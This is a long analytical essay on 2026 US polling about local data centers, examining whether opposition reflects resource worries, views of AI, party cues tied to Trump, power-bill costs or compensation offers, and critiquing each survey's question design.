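In April 2026, Gallup asked members of its web panel who opposed a local data center to explain why in their own words. Half mentioned its use of resources, including 18% who named water and 18% who named energy. Another 22% mentioned quality of life and 16% pollution, according to The Washington Times (2026), while 14% expressed negative views of AI in general.

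Gallup had a separate category for specific concerns about AI, which Masley puts at 13%. Gallup did not say how many people fell into both categories, so he concludes that between 14% and 27% of opponents mentioned AI. Zac Hill, quoted in the LessWrong essay, counted more categories as AI-related and got a maximum of 41%. By any of these counts, most opponents gave their reasons without mentioning AI.

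Two-thirds of supporters cited economic benefits, including 55% who mentioned jobs, and only small shares mentioned what AI could do for technology or for them. If the local question were a vote on AI, we would expect more supporters to praise AI.

People mention AI much more when the pollster mentions it first. In its June survey, the UVA National Security Institute listed five factors (AI development, quality of life, the local economy, the environment and local resources) and asked how much each had influenced people's judgment. Close to 80% of both supporters and opponents said all five, including AI development, had influenced them. When the same survey asked an open question, opponents' most common words were "water", "resources" and "environment".

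Both methods are biased. People readily agree that a factor on a list had some influence, so the 80% is too high. They answer an open question with whatever comes to mind first, and by 2026 Americans had seen years of news stories about data centers and water, so the share who mention AI without prompting is probably too low.

Clark and colleagues asked 2,187 people in March 2026 for their biggest environmental concern about data centers. More than 45% chose electricity use, 27% water use, 12% groundwater contamination and 5% noise. Because the question covered only environmental concerns, respondents could not answer that they were worried about AI taking their job.

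The same problem affects the best record of what residents say in public. *Local community opposition to data centers is clear and growing* (Rauh, Reece and Simko, 2026) identified 1,707 local government meetings where data centers were discussed and used a language model to classify about 10,000 passages from the transcripts. Land use, electricity, infrastructure, utilities and water each came up in 25% to 40% of the meetings, and noise and traffic in 10% to 15%. At meetings where members of the public did most of the talking, the share of negative passages was about 60 percentage points higher than the share of positive ones, while at meetings where only officials spoke, the positive share was nearly 25 points higher.

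Rauh and colleagues had no category for AI in their list of topics, so their results can't show how often speakers objected to it. Speakers also have a reason not to mention AI, since officials can't act on that objection.

That reason doesn't apply to an anonymous web survey such as Gallup's, where nobody needs to persuade a zoning board. If Gallup's respondents said water when they meant AI, they probably didn't realize it. The LessWrong essay argues that people don't know why they are opposed and latch onto whatever complaint is available. As evidence, it cites how little opinion changes when developers answer the complaints, and quotes the journalist Jasmine Sun, who heard "I don't believe them" in reply to promises about cooling, taxes and jobs.

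Residents' disbelief of a developer's claims is weak evidence of a hidden motive, though, because a resident who thinks the developer is lying about water still objects over water.

Masley answers that pollsters should take people at their word, and admits that this conclusion would suit him. One of Change Research's results is also a problem for him. In its March 2025 survey, 65% of voters still supported building data centers in the country, but energy demand already came up in nearly a third of the substantive comments about them. The complaint was common well before most people were opposed, so it can't explain the opposition by itself. Either the complaint came to matter more as power bills became a bigger story, or people added new reasons and kept giving the old one.

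After surveying registered voters, Milltown Partners concluded that opposition to data centers comes more from "broader concerns about AI, Big Tech, and economic fairness" than from proximity (quoted in Redmond Channel Partner, 2026). But the same respondents named energy, water and pressure on local infrastructure among their main objections, and higher power bills can worry people who live far from any data center.

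### Do views of AI predict opposition?

Researchers can check whether the people who dislike AI are the same people who oppose data centers, instead of asking people for their reasons. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's summer 2026 survey allows an indirect check, because people who use AI tend to think better of it.

| AI use in the past month | Expect AI to harm the country | Oppose a local data center |
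|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 64% |
| Light | 40% | 60% |
| Heavy | 29% | 60% |

Heavy users were 25 points less likely than nonusers to expect harm from AI, but only 4 points less likely to oppose a local data center. If people's opinion of AI decided their answer to the local question, most of the 25-point gap should have appeared there too. Age may hide part of the connection, because opposition was highest among adults under 30, at 70%. If they are also the heaviest users, their opposition would offset some of the effect of heavy users' better opinion of AI.

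Clark and Halsey found a much stronger connection in Caltech's December 2025 survey, where frequent and moderate users of AI were 20% more supportive of a local data center. Younger people were also more supportive, the opposite of Annenberg's result. Clark and Halsey's respondents had just read that the data center was for training AI, so they may have answered based on their opinion of AI. Annenberg's question didn't mention AI.

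Opinion may also have changed. Gallup's March poll, which fell between the two, found almost no difference by age. If frequent users and young people were more favorable in December but no longer were by the summer, then liking AI did less and less to keep people from turning against data centers. Kennedy found that more Americans saw data centers as bad for the environment and energy costs in September than in January, while Annenberg's measure of opinion about AI held steady.

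Environmental worry predicts opposition better than AI use does. In Gallup's March poll, 78% of people who worried about the quality of the environment opposed a local data center, compared with 52% of those who did not. The gap was much smaller for worry about the cost and supply of energy (73% against 65%). But about half of the people who did not worry about the environment were opposed too, and water and pollution are unlikely to be their main reasons.

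Some opponents may distrust whoever is building. Most of the big technology companies remain popular. In the polls Masley cites, only 5% of Americans strongly disapproved of Google, 7% of Microsoft and 8% of Amazon, though 22% strongly disapproved of Meta. But Cole's respondents rated an unnamed "data center developer", and a person can like Google and still distrust a developer she has never heard of. A pollster could test this by naming a well-known company as the builder for a random half of the sample. Lower opposition in that half would show that people were judging the builder. If opposition were no lower, distrust of an unknown developer would not be the main reason for it.

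## Do party signals move the answer?

Besides the building and the company behind it, a respondent may be judging the politician who wants it built. In its January 2026 poll for POLITICO, Public First asked about building more data centers in the United States in two ways. One version mentioned no politician. The other described a push by President Trump to develop AI models by building data centers across the country. Plautz and Marshall give the results:

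| Group | Support for a plan to build more | Support for Trump's push | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harris voters, 2024 | 49% | 28% | −21 |
| Undecided about the midterms | 36% | 15% | −21 |
| Women | 41% | 26% | −15 |
| Men | 58% | 46% | −12 |

Based on the figures for men and women, an estimated 36% of all adults supported Trump's push, compared with 50% for the plan without his name. In the same poll, 37% supported a data center within three miles of their home, so tying the buildout to Trump and AI lowered support about as much as placing a data center nearby.

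Support fell 21 points among both Harris voters and undecided voters, but undecided voters started with lower support, so their drop was larger in log-odds (1.16, compared with 0.90 for Harris voters). Among Trump's 2024 voters, 61% supported the plan without his name. Their support probably changed little, since Plautz and Marshall report sharp falls only among Democrats and undecided voters.

### What else changed in the question

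Plautz and Marshall do not say whether each version went to a random half of the sample or everyone answered both. If the sample was split, the falls are too large to be chance. Assuming a third of the sample voted for Harris, the margin of error on the 21-point difference would be about ±7 points. If everyone answered both, a Harris voter who had just approved the plan could see that Trump was the new element and answer accordingly, which would enlarge the effect. She might also have repeated her first answer to seem consistent, which would shrink it.

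A bigger problem is that the second version also named AI and gave the buildout a purpose. In Change Research's April experiment, a passing mention of AI lowered national support by 2 points. In Public First's August poll for ITIF, support was 11 points lower for data centers that train AI than for those with everyday uses. If AI accounts for between 2 and 11 points of the January fall, Trump's name accounts for the remaining 3 to 12.

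Barry Rabe, a public policy scholar at the University of Michigan, told Plautz and Marshall that both labels carry political baggage. He thought Trump's name was more damaging among Democrats and undecided voters because their support fell most. But in the August poll, tying the buildings to AI also lowered net support twice as much among people planning to vote Democratic as among those planning to vote Republican, so either label would produce a large fall among Harris voters.

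A pollster could separate the effect of naming Trump from the effect of naming AI by testing four versions of the question. The versions would name Trump, AI, both or neither, and each would go to a random quarter of the sample.

### How a party cue works

Survey researchers use the term "party cue" for a mention of a politician or party that backs or opposes a policy. A cue can be informative, because someone who knows a politician's general outlook can guess what kind of policy he would support. It can also appeal to loyalty, leading people to adopt their leader's position whatever it is. The two effects are hard to separate because most politicians take positions that fit their party's ideology.

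Trump has spoken both for and against measures on subjects such as gun control and trade, which makes him useful for testing party signals. In *Does issue importance attenuate partisan cue-taking?*, Barber and Pope (2023) describe an experiment they published in 2019. They told people that Trump supported either the liberal or the conservative side of various policies. His supporters, even those with strong ideological views, moved toward whichever side he was said to favor. Barack Obama's name had a weaker effect among Democrats.

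The 2023 article reports a follow-up on whether people who care about an issue are harder to sway. Shortly before the 2018 congressional election, 978 people rated how much they cared about 20 issues, from "not at all" to "very much". After the election, they gave their position on each issue. For each person and issue, the question randomly mentioned a liberal position of Trump's, a conservative one or none. Because the ratings came weeks earlier, these cues could not have affected them.

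Barber and Pope scored support for the liberal side as 1, opposition as −1 and "don't know" as 0. The average of these scores equals net support, so their results convert directly to points. The table shows how far each cue moved Republicans' net support for the liberal side.

| Position attributed to Trump | Republicans who did not care at all | Republicans who cared very much |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal | +32 | +22 |
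| Conservative | −6 | −18 |

A 22-point rise in net support is equivalent to 11 in every 100 people switching from opposing a policy to supporting it. Republicans who cared a lot about an issue were about a third less responsive when Trump took the liberal side, and about three times as responsive when he took the conservative side. The 6-point effect was too small to distinguish from zero.

The evidence that party cues move people's answers is stronger than the evidence that the effect depends on how much people care about the issue. The 95% range for the liberal cue was 17 to 46 points among people who did not care and 13 to 31 among those who cared very much, so the ranges overlap heavily. Only 3% of ratings were "not at all", so the left-hand column depends on a line fitted mostly to people who cared more. Barber and Pope also found no such pattern when they used how much the public as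 a whole cared about an issue instead of each person's own rating.

For data centers, the result depends on which side Republicans consider conservative. Republicans who care about the subject should follow Trump more readily if they associate data centers with growth and competition with China, but resist if they see a technology company taking farmland with the help of a tax break. Even then, the experiment suggests they would resist only in part, since Trump moved the most committed Republicans by 22 points.

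Most of the movement in POLITICO's result came from people who had not voted for Trump. Harris voters were turning away from him, whereas Barber and Pope's table describes people following their own leader. Barber and Pope acknowledge that they can't tell whether people responded to Trump himself or to the party he leads. If people were responding to Trump himself, the effect may end when he leaves office.

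### The parties and AI

Republicans used to be more worried about AI than Democrats, but by 2025 the parties were about equally worried because concern had risen among Democrats and fallen among Republicans. According to Anderson and Bishop (2025), in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, the share of Democrats who felt more concerned than excited about AI rose from 31% in 2021 to 46% in 2023 and 51% in June 2025. The Republican share fell 9 points between 2023 and 2025, to 50%, which implies that it was about 59% in 2023, 13 points above the Democratic share.

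A question about government divided them far more. In March 2025, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. For the European Union, the figures were a third of Republicans and 54% of Democrats. Asking people whether they trust the United States makes them think of whoever is running it, so the question contains a party cue even though it names nobody.

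By 2026, AI companies had partisan reputations too. In the Axios Harris poll of corporate reputations, OpenAI's score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026, according to The Washington Times (2026). The gaps for Nvidia, Meta and X also grew in the same direction. In the same poll, 35% of Democrats and 44% of Republicans said their opinion of AI had improved over the past year, so the newspaper goes too far in saying that Democrats now have almost no favorable view of AI companies.

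Anthropic's score differed by only 1 point between the parties. Earlier in the year, Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using its products after the company refused to let the government use them for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. This public fight plausibly explains why Anthropic did not gain the Republican following that other companies did. But the poll first included Anthropic in 2026, so there is no earlier score to compare.

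The parties are closer on regulating AI. In an AI Policy Institute poll, 76% of Democrats and 64% of Republicans supported a formal government review of the most advanced models before release, according to the Fort Worth Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?*. The Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* describes another survey that found the same 12-point difference on strict regulation (66% and 54%). Its researchers concluded that party had no significant effect once they accounted for race, education, gender, income, age and ideology. That conclusion is too strong, because American liberals are mostly Democrats and conservatives mostly Republicans, so removing the effect of ideology also removes much of the effect of party.

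Many people still don't see AI as a partisan issue. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether Harris would have handled various issues better than Trump, 24% said she would have done about the same on AI regulation, the largest share to give that answer on any issue. The figure was 22% among both Democrats and Republicans.

### How a new issue becomes partisan

Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, asked why early AI laws in American states drew votes from both parties. They surveyed state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022 and then followed the debates over bills that passed in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. They identified four things that can set the parties against each other:

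- the problem that a law is supposed to solve
- the policy tool, such as a study commission or a ban
- the people who campaign for or against it
- the existing area of policy in which legislators place it

Legislators have some choice over the last of these, and Jacobson and colleagues call making that choice "subsystem shopping". AI could fall under insurance, policing or education, so a bill's sponsor could look for an area where the parties were not already fighting. Such areas became harder to find as lobbying became more organized and proposals more demanding.

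Only 129 of the 7,355 legislators the researchers contacted took part, about 2%. The researchers also studied only bills that became law, which leaves out those that failed because the parties disagreed.

The argument implies that a data center dispute about zoning should stay less partisan than one about climate change. Teirstein and Yoder, in *America's data center backlash is bipartisan*, quote a Data Center Watch report that found Republican officials often raise tax incentives and strain on the grid, while Democrats focus on the environment and resource use. Officials from both parties can vote against the same building for these different reasons. They would have more trouble agreeing on a law, because a Republican who wants to end a tax break may not want new environmental rules.

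Opponents of fracking, a method of extracting gas by forcing water into buried rock, had a similar alliance until fossil fuel lobbyists and Republican officials presented them as a threat to energy production and jobs. "This feels to me like the early days of the fracking fight," Alex Beauchamp of the campaign group Food and Water Watch, who worked on New York's 2014 ban, told Teirstein and Yoder. He had expected other states to follow New York, but only five states ban fracking today.

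### The party gap on a nearby data center

Party differences on local data centers have grown since January. The table shows opposition in four polls. POLITICO groups people by their 2024 vote, and the other polls group them by party. The Reuters/Ipsos figures are rounded; Volcovici and Lange give them as two-thirds and half.

| Poll, 2026 | Democrats or Harris voters | Republicans or Trump voters | Difference |
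|---|---|---|---|
| POLITICO, January | 33% | 26% | 7 |
| Gallup, March | 75% | 63% | 12 |
| Reuters/Ipsos, June | about 67% | about 50% | about 17 |
| POLITICO, July | 53% | 33% | 20 |

The steady rise is partly a coincidence, because the pollsters asked different questions and only POLITICO's clearly had a neutral option. The fair comparison is between the two POLITICO polls, where the difference nearly tripled in six months, rising 13 points. If each group made up a third of the sample, the margin of error on that rise would be about ±7 points.

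None of the four questions named a politician. Democrats may have connected data centers with Trump through the news, so that by July they needed no reminder. They may also have reacted to reports about water and pollution, since Gallup found that people who worry about the environment are much more opposed to data centers. Either reaction would widen the party gap, so the trend alone can't distinguish them.

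The party gap on data centers was still typical of energy projects. In Gallup's March poll, Democrats and Republicans differed by 14 points on a nuclear plant and 12 on a data center. Echelon Insights' *Friday Findings* compared several hypothetical projects in the respondent's community, and green energy split the parties most. Democrats and Republicans can evidently disagree about a nearby project once their parties have taken sides on the technology.

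### Opposition in both parties

The parties are growing further apart, but most Republicans and most Democrats still oppose a local data center when a poll offers no neutral option. Gallup found this in March, as did the UVA National Security Institute in June. When there is a neutral option, as in POLITICO's polls, Republican opposition usually falls below half, so the claim of a bipartisan majority depends partly on the answers offered.

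Party signals should have the most influence on Trump's strongest supporters. In CNBC's October figures, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026), 55% of MAGA supporters wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress works on regulations, and 27% preferred a pause. Only 29% would support a data center within 10 miles of home, and 40% would oppose one. Trump had given these supporters a clear signal, but most did not follow it when the question was about their own area.

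The signal may have had some effect, though. Support was 24% among Republicans and Republican-leaning voters, 13% in the whole electorate and 4% among Democrats. Among MAGA supporters, 40% were opposed, compared with 63% of voters overall. We cannot tell how much of this was Trump's doing without a survey of the same people from before he began promoting data centers, because MAGA supporters may already have liked large building projects.

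Ideology seems to work in the opposite direction. Teirstein and Yoder report that 53% of conservative Republicans opposed a local data center, compared with 44% of moderate Republicans. Anthony Leiserowitz, who directs Yale's program on climate change communication, said he wasn't sure he had ever seen conservative Republicans closer to liberal Democrats than moderate Republicans were. If Republicans were only taking their cue from the president, conservatives would not be more opposed than moderates. This result and CNBC's can both be right, because a person can be very conservative without being devoted to Trump.

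Republicans have also received mixed signals. Trump wrote that communities should refuse data centers only if they want to be "backwards and poor", but he also said that Republican candidates who oppose them don't need to follow his lead, according to Atmos' *Welcome to the Data Center Election*. In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott, a firm Trump ally, urged legislators to regulate data centers aggressively. Steve Bannon on the right and Bernie Sanders on the left have both attacked AI as a threat to working people, Axios noted in June. Barber and Pope cite Alexander Agadjanian (2020), who found that conflicting messages from within a party weaken its cues.

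Trump's supporters seem to show some independence from him on national AI policy as well as on local buildings. The Institute for Family Studies, which opposes Republican efforts to stop states from regulating AI, found that Trump voters in Republican states were more supportive of candidates who would regulate AI companies and hold them liable for harm. However, the institute has a stake in that result, and respondents gave up nothing by supporting a hypothetical candidate.

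### National and local answers compared

Party sorting predicts that supporters of different parties will disagree more about data centers nationally than about one nearby. A party cue should therefore change answers to the national question more than answers to the local one. No published experiment seems to have tested this by adding the same politician's name to both questions. The POLITICO comparison covered only the country as a whole, and Barber and Pope's policy questions did not vary the location.

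Polls that asked both questions without a cue give little support to the prediction. In Change Research's December 2025 survey, the parties' supporters were 23 points apart on both the local and the national question. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, Republicans were only slightly more likely than Democrats to support rapid construction, but the parties were about 17 points apart on opposition to a data center in their community. That looks like the reverse of the prediction, although a difference in support and a difference in opposition are not strictly comparable.

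There is still a reasonable case that a politician's name would matter less locally, because a person thinking about a site down the road has more to judge it by than who supports it and probably cares more about the outcome. If caring more reduced the cue's effect by a third, as it did when Trump took the liberal side in Barber and Pope's experiment, the 21-point fall among Harris voters would shrink to 14 points on the local question. This is a rough guess, because it uses a result about Republicans following their leader to predict how Democrats would react to him.

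A poll the size of POLITICO's could not detect a difference that small. The test needs four random groups, which get either the national or the local question, with or without Trump's name. If Harris voters made up a third of POLITICO's 2,093 respondents, there would be about 700 of them, or 175 in each group. The margin of error on the difference between the effects of naming Trump on the two questions would then be about ±15 points. Reducing it to ±7 would take a sample of roughly 9,400 adults.

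Even a large experiment might now be too late to measure the full effect of Trump's name. If Democrats already think of him when they hear about data centers, naming him will have little effect on their answers to either question. A pollster might learn more by naming the people who decide on local projects. A county commissioner's support could reassure a resident who trusts him, or convince her that the developer has influenced him.

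## Do costs and payments move the answer?

A nearby data center could raise residents' power bills, but most pollsters don't specify by how much. Some have named a figure, and others have asked how much money would change a respondent's mind. These are trade-off questions, which attach a cost, a payment or a competing goal to a policy, and they are the most direct test of self-interest. If people weigh their own gains and losses, a higher bill should lower support and a large enough payment should raise it.

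### A higher power bill

In its January 2026 poll for POLITICO, Public First asked how people would feel about a local data center that raised their monthly energy bill. Plautz and Marshall report that an extra $10 halved support. With a $25 increase, 39% supported the project and 48% opposed it, and with a $50 increase, almost 60% opposed it.

These are not percentages of all Americans. Plautz and Marshall give the base only for the $25 figures, which describe people who had originally said they could support a data center. The other figures probably describe the same group. All of its members start as supporters, so halving their support leaves 50% at $10, and 39% at $25 continues the decline. Since 37% of adults had supported a data center within three miles of home, the results can be converted roughly to shares of the whole population:

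| Rise in monthly bill | Support among original supporters | Support among all adults |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 37% |
| $10 | about 50% | about 19% |
| $25 | 39% | about 14% |
| $50 | 39% or less | 14% or less |

The last column assumes that nobody who was neutral or opposed became a supporter on hearing that bills would rise.

A $10 monthly increase cut support for the project by about half, while raising the increase to $25 lowered support by only another 11 points. Many supporters may have expected so little benefit from a data center that $120 a year outweighed it. Or the mention of any increase may have made them think about their power bills, in which case the amount hardly mattered. Asking about a $1 increase would have helped distinguish between these explanations. A 2023 University of Chicago poll on climate change, which Plautz and Marshall cite, found that a majority was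 willing to pay $1 a month. In that poll, 43% would pay $10 and 36% would pay $40, a drop of only 7 points when the price quadrupled.

Public First seems to have asked the same people about a series of rising prices, and this method can exaggerate how much price matters. When only the price changes between questions, respondents can see what the pollster is interested in and may feel they ought to react. They also compare $25 with the $10 they have just heard, which makes it look expensive, while someone who heard only $25 would compare it with their whole power bill. Refusing $25 is also sensible bargaining if the company seemed ready to build for $10.

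The starting group also included only people who had just expressed support, so any change of answer counted as a loss, even if it had nothing to do with money. Zaller and Feldman's work on unstable answers suggests that some people would have switched even if the pollster had just repeated the original question.

A pollster can avoid both problems by randomly dividing respondents into groups, then quoting one group no price and each of the others a single price. If Public First had divided its roughly 770 supporters into four such groups, the margin of error on the difference between any two would have been about ±10 points. That is precise enough to confirm the large fall at $10 but barely enough to distinguish responses at $10 from those at $25.

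Christopher Borick, a political scientist at Muhlenberg College, told Plautz and Marshall that the quick fall shows how weakly people may hold their support. That seems right even if the method enlarged the fall, since people with firm views should resist a leading series of questions. But the fall doesn't show that power bills are the main reason for opposition, and the Salata Institute found that expected quality of life mattered more. The POLITICO series included no opponents, so it cannot show how lower bills would affect their views.

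### Naming a price

In June 2026 the UVA National Security Institute surveyed more than 3,200 adults, of whom 2,642 opposed a local data center or had no opinion. It asked these non-supporters to imagine that a technology company "willing to negotiate terms with the local residents" was about to agree on a one-time tax rebate for all residents. They then stated how large the rebate would have to be for them to say they supported the project.

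The median answer was $10,000, and 22% of non-supporters would require more than $1 million. The institute calculated that paying the median to everyone in a median-sized county would cost $240 million, which implies about 24,000 residents. A developer could conceivably afford this, since $240 million is a little over 1% of the $20 billion that Amazon has pledged to spend on data centers in Pennsylvania.

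If people's answers are taken at face value, the offer would also work. It would win over half of the non-supporters, who make up about four-fifths of the public, and raise support from under 20% to nearly 60%. This fits self-interest better than a judgment about AI, since money doesn't improve the technology. The 22% who asked for a million dollars to tolerate a building are probably refusing, and their reasons may be AI, the landscape or dislike of the offer itself.

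But the answers are weak evidence about what people would accept. Nobody was going to pay, so respondents could ask for a very high amount without losing a real deal. The question also described a company ready to negotiate, which gave them a reason to start high. Few people have ever put a price on a neighboring building, and respondents had no project, site or neighbors' offers to compare it with.

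*Data Center Public Sentiment*, an unsigned analysis, covers 2,523 raw responses that seem to come from an early batch of the institute's data. One person entered −1 and another entered 10^308, which alone raised the average price to about 4 × 10^304 dollars. Another 140 people asked for more than $1 billion.

The size of the largest answers doesn't affect the median, but dropping the people who gave them does. The analysis counts supporters as asking for $0. With everyone included, the median was $5,000. It fell to $2,500 without the 141 people who asked for more than $1 billion, and to $1,000 without the 323 who asked for more than $1 million. People who type impossible sums are mostly saying no, so leaving them out makes the payment needed to win support look smaller than it is. Some people might also enter $0 to mean that no amount was enough, a possibility raised in the output when the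 researchers had the AI model Claude simulate responses to the question.

The answers still contained some information, because the median rose with household income. It was $10,000 for households with incomes under $75,000, $25,000 for those between $75,000 and $150,000, and $50,000 for those above. We would expect richer people to ask for more if they were thinking seriously about the money, because a given sum matters less to them. The ranking of groups is therefore more believable than the dollar amounts.

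The two polls also show that answers depend on who pays. About half of the data center supporters in POLITICO's poll withdrew their support over a cost of $10 a month, while the median non-supporter in the Virginia survey wanted compensation equal to 83 years of such payments. Some of that difference is to be expected because these were different people. But people generally demand more to accept a loss than they would pay to obtain the same thing, so asking "what would you pay?" and "what would you take?" can produce very different estimates of the same opinion.

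### When an offer lowers support

A payment can even reduce support. In *The Cost of Price Incentives* (1997), the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee described two surveys of Swiss residents about a possible nuclear waste site in their community. Solving for Pattern's *Crowding-out* (2013), a blog post on the research, gives the results:

| Survey | Would accept the site | Would accept it with a payment |
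|---|---|---|
| 305 residents | 50.8% | 24.6% |
| 206 residents | 41.0% | 27.4% |

Acceptance fell by half in the larger survey and by a third in the smaller one. The size of the payment made no difference.

Frey and Oberholzer-Gee explained this as "crowding out", in which an outside reward weakens a person's own motive for doing something. A resident may accept the site because the waste has to go somewhere and it is her turn to help. Once the government offers money, accepting looks less like a civic duty and more like a sale, and she may refuse.

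Larger payments did no better, which helps to rule out other explanations. A bigger offer should have persuaded more residents if they had refused because the first was stingy, and frightened more if they had taken the money as a sign of danger. Wolsink's warning that compensation can look like a bribe is harder to separate from crowding out, since a bribe of any size can be insulting.

Later research on crowding out has had mixed results. In one field experiment, paying blood donors discouraged women but not men. Other studies found that lotteries and ordinary rewards increased donations.

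The Virginia survey could not have detected crowding out. It asked the rebate question only of people who didn't already support a data center, so it could record gains in support but not losses. In the Swiss surveys, support fell among people who had been willing to help without payment. To compare the two effects, a pollster would have to offer a rebate to a random half of all respondents, including supporters, and describe the same project without a rebate to the other half.

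Crowding out is probably a smaller risk for data centers than for nuclear waste. Switzerland had to put its waste somewhere, whereas a private company chooses to build a data center for profit. Few Americans are likely to feel a duty to live beside one, and fewer than one in five supported a local data center before anyone mentioned money. Even if an offer led half of those people to stop supporting it, support would fall by about 9 points. The Virginia answers imply a gain of about 40 points, though that figure depends on the hypothetical sums.

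### Investments in the community

A developer can also spend money on the town rather than on individual residents. The UVA National Security Institute later ran a randomized experiment on which investments people prefer, dividing respondents among four conditions and asking their opinion before and after. The institute's October overview describes the design but doesn't rank the investments.

Asking the same people before and after shows how much each person's answer changed, so it can detect smaller effects than comparing separate groups. But as with a series of rising prices, respondents can see what changed between the questions. Asking another group twice without mentioning an investment would show how much answers change simply because the pollster asked again.

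In April 2026, Global Strategy Group asked voters to pick the best reasons to support a data center in their community. Climate Power's *Data Center Survey Analysis* (2026), which presents the full results, reports that 39% put local jobs in their top three, more than any other reason. New tax revenue and national security each got 31%, and upgrades to the local power grid got 29%. About a quarter of voters, and a third of independents, found none of the reasons convincing.

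Rainey Center's *Data Centers* (2026) reports a May poll of 1,010 registered voters in which 42% said they would be more supportive of a project that came with grid upgrades benefiting all residents. Two-thirds supported requiring a "community benefits agreement", in which the developer commits to local hiring, infrastructure and payments before construction begins.

The word "requiring" may matter. Of the four kinds of builder that Cole's respondents judged, data center developers were the most likely to be seen as ready to break promises, so respondents may give little weight to an offer that a company can withdraw. The Rainey Center found the same doubt about the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, under which companies promise to generate their own electricity so that residents' prices don't change. While 56% supported the pledge, 61% wanted Congress to make it binding, and 15% thought a voluntary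 promise was enough.

The response to the pledge also qualifies the last section's findings about Trump's name. Pollsters told respondents that he had announced the pledge, and 48% of Harris voters still supported it. Protection from higher bills apparently offset some of the loss in support that his name causes among Democrats.

### Clean power

Organizations with a stake in the outcome have run most of the tests of whether better terms change voters' answers. The main finding from Climate Power, a clean energy group, is that clean power turns opposition to a local data center into support. In Global Strategy Group's April survey, net support for a data center in the voter's own community was −9. When the question specified "clean energy like wind and solar instead of fossil fuels", 58% of the same voters were in favor and 27% were opposed, so net support rose to +31.

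Global Strategy Group describes this as changing the conversation entirely. But its survey also asked about individual energy sources, and those results are less favorable to the sponsor's argument:

| How the local data center gets its power | Support | Oppose | Net support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not stated | 35% | 44% | −9 |
| New wind and solar instead of fossil fuels | 62% | 23% | +39 |
| New natural gas plants | 48% | 34% | +14 |
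| New nuclear plants | 37% | 47% | −10 |
| New diesel and gas generators next to the site | 31% | 49% | −18 |
| New coal plants | 31% | 52% | −21 |

Naming natural gas, a fossil fuel, raised net support by 23 points, nearly half of the 48-point rise that wind and solar produced in the same list. Part of the wind and solar effect therefore probably comes from the promise of new power plants, which could reassure people that the data center won't use up the town's power supply. The rest seems to come from wind and solar themselves, since coal and diesel lowered support.

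An earlier Climate Power survey (2026) found net support of +25 for data centers powered by clean energy and −16 for those powered by "fossil fuels." Judging by the April table, the phrase "fossil fuels" makes people think of coal more than gas. A sponsor could therefore use it to get a larger difference, but it is a poor way to measure what people think of gas-powered data centers.

Clean energy also works partly as a party cue. It raised net support by 54 points among Democrats, 40 among Republicans outside the MAGA movement and 13 among MAGA Republicans. Self-interest can't easily explain why the same power plant would raise support four times as much among Democrats as among MAGA Republicans. Still, clean energy had one of its largest effects in the rural counties with disputed projects, where support rose from 26% to 53%. People there had heard the most about real projects, which suggests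 that better terms could reduce their objections.

Voters were more willing to have a wind- and solar-powered data center in their own community (58%) than to have data centers built in the country (43%). The national question didn't mention clean energy, so this doesn't mean that the local gap has reversed. The effect of clean power on the gap is unknown because nobody asked both questions with the same condition.

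### What one side of the argument can do

Global Strategy Group also had voters read arguments for three positions. The argument for clean-powered data centers was at least somewhat convincing to 73%, the one for gas-powered data centers to 67%, and the one for a moratorium on building data centers to 81%. If the same voters rated all three, at least 54% found both the moratorium and clean-power arguments convincing. Voters evidently call arguments convincing readily, and doing so doesn't commit them to a position.

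The Rainey Center's test of a message about water recycling shows a further problem. Its pollsters told voters that modern data centers recycle water much as car washes do, and that many reuse the same water for up to ten years. They then asked the voters whether "knowing this information" changed their view, and 37% said they were more supportive while 6% said less. The center reported the 31-point difference as a swing in support.

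The Rainey Center's 31 points are the share of people who said they had become more favorable minus the share who said they had become less favorable. That isn't a swing in support, because neither group had to change sides. If all 37% who said they had become more favorable were already supporters, the number of supporters would be the same as before. Climate Power's 40-point change, from −9 to +31, compares two answers about whether to build, so the two figures measure different things.

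The Rainey Center also read voters eight arguments in favor of data centers and asked whether each made them more or less likely to support construction. All eight scored between +24 and +37. The highest score went to the claim that people had spread lies about data centers and that the centers actually bring their own power and recycle water. Even a reminder that data centers make it cheap to stream television scored +26. Because all eight scores were similar, the question format probably explains much of the result. Voters who have just heard a plausible benefit and no objection would find it awkward to say that it made them less supportive.

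In a campaign, someone who hears about recycled water will also hear from an opponent about power bills, and the ads of 2026 were overwhelmingly negative. A fair test would randomly assign people to get the favorable statement, an unfavorable one, both or neither, and then ask everyone the same question about building. Brodeur and colleagues' experiment on AI and the environment came close to this design and found that negative texts changed beliefs somewhat more than positive ones.

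The center-left think tank Third Way wants the United States to build more data centers. *What's in It for Me?* (Sagatelova and Becker, 2026) reports its finding that only 43% would support a data center even if it used no water and passed no costs on to ratepayers, while 41% would oppose it. That 43% is probably closer than Climate Power's 58% to the most support that better terms can win, partly because Third Way would have liked a different result. The finding also suggests that people have objections beyond water use and bills.

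### Rules for AI as a condition

The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, polled 1,007 likely voters in June on whether AI safety guardrails, which don't directly benefit the neighbors, would change their view of a local data center. *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* (2026) reports that they preferred to keep a data center out of their community by 57% to 21% if it came with no AI-specific rules, but accepted one by 47% to 38% if the guardrails were attached.

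The guardrails appear to have persuaded people by themselves, not because the phrase "no AI-specific rules" made the alternative frightening. Among those who took a side, 73% opposed the data center without rules. Other pollsters that month didn't mention rules and found about 80% opposed, so the unregulated version doesn't seem to have been unusually off-putting.

AI safety rules don't make a data center quieter or lower anyone's bill. If the 26-point rise in support is real, some opponents must be judging AI itself, as the verdict explanation predicts. The result should be read with caution, though, because the sponsor has an interest in it and few people would vote against something as reassuring as "guardrails". When the institute asked voters to choose between a data center with guardrails and one without rules, 74% chose the one with guardrails and 6% the one without rules.

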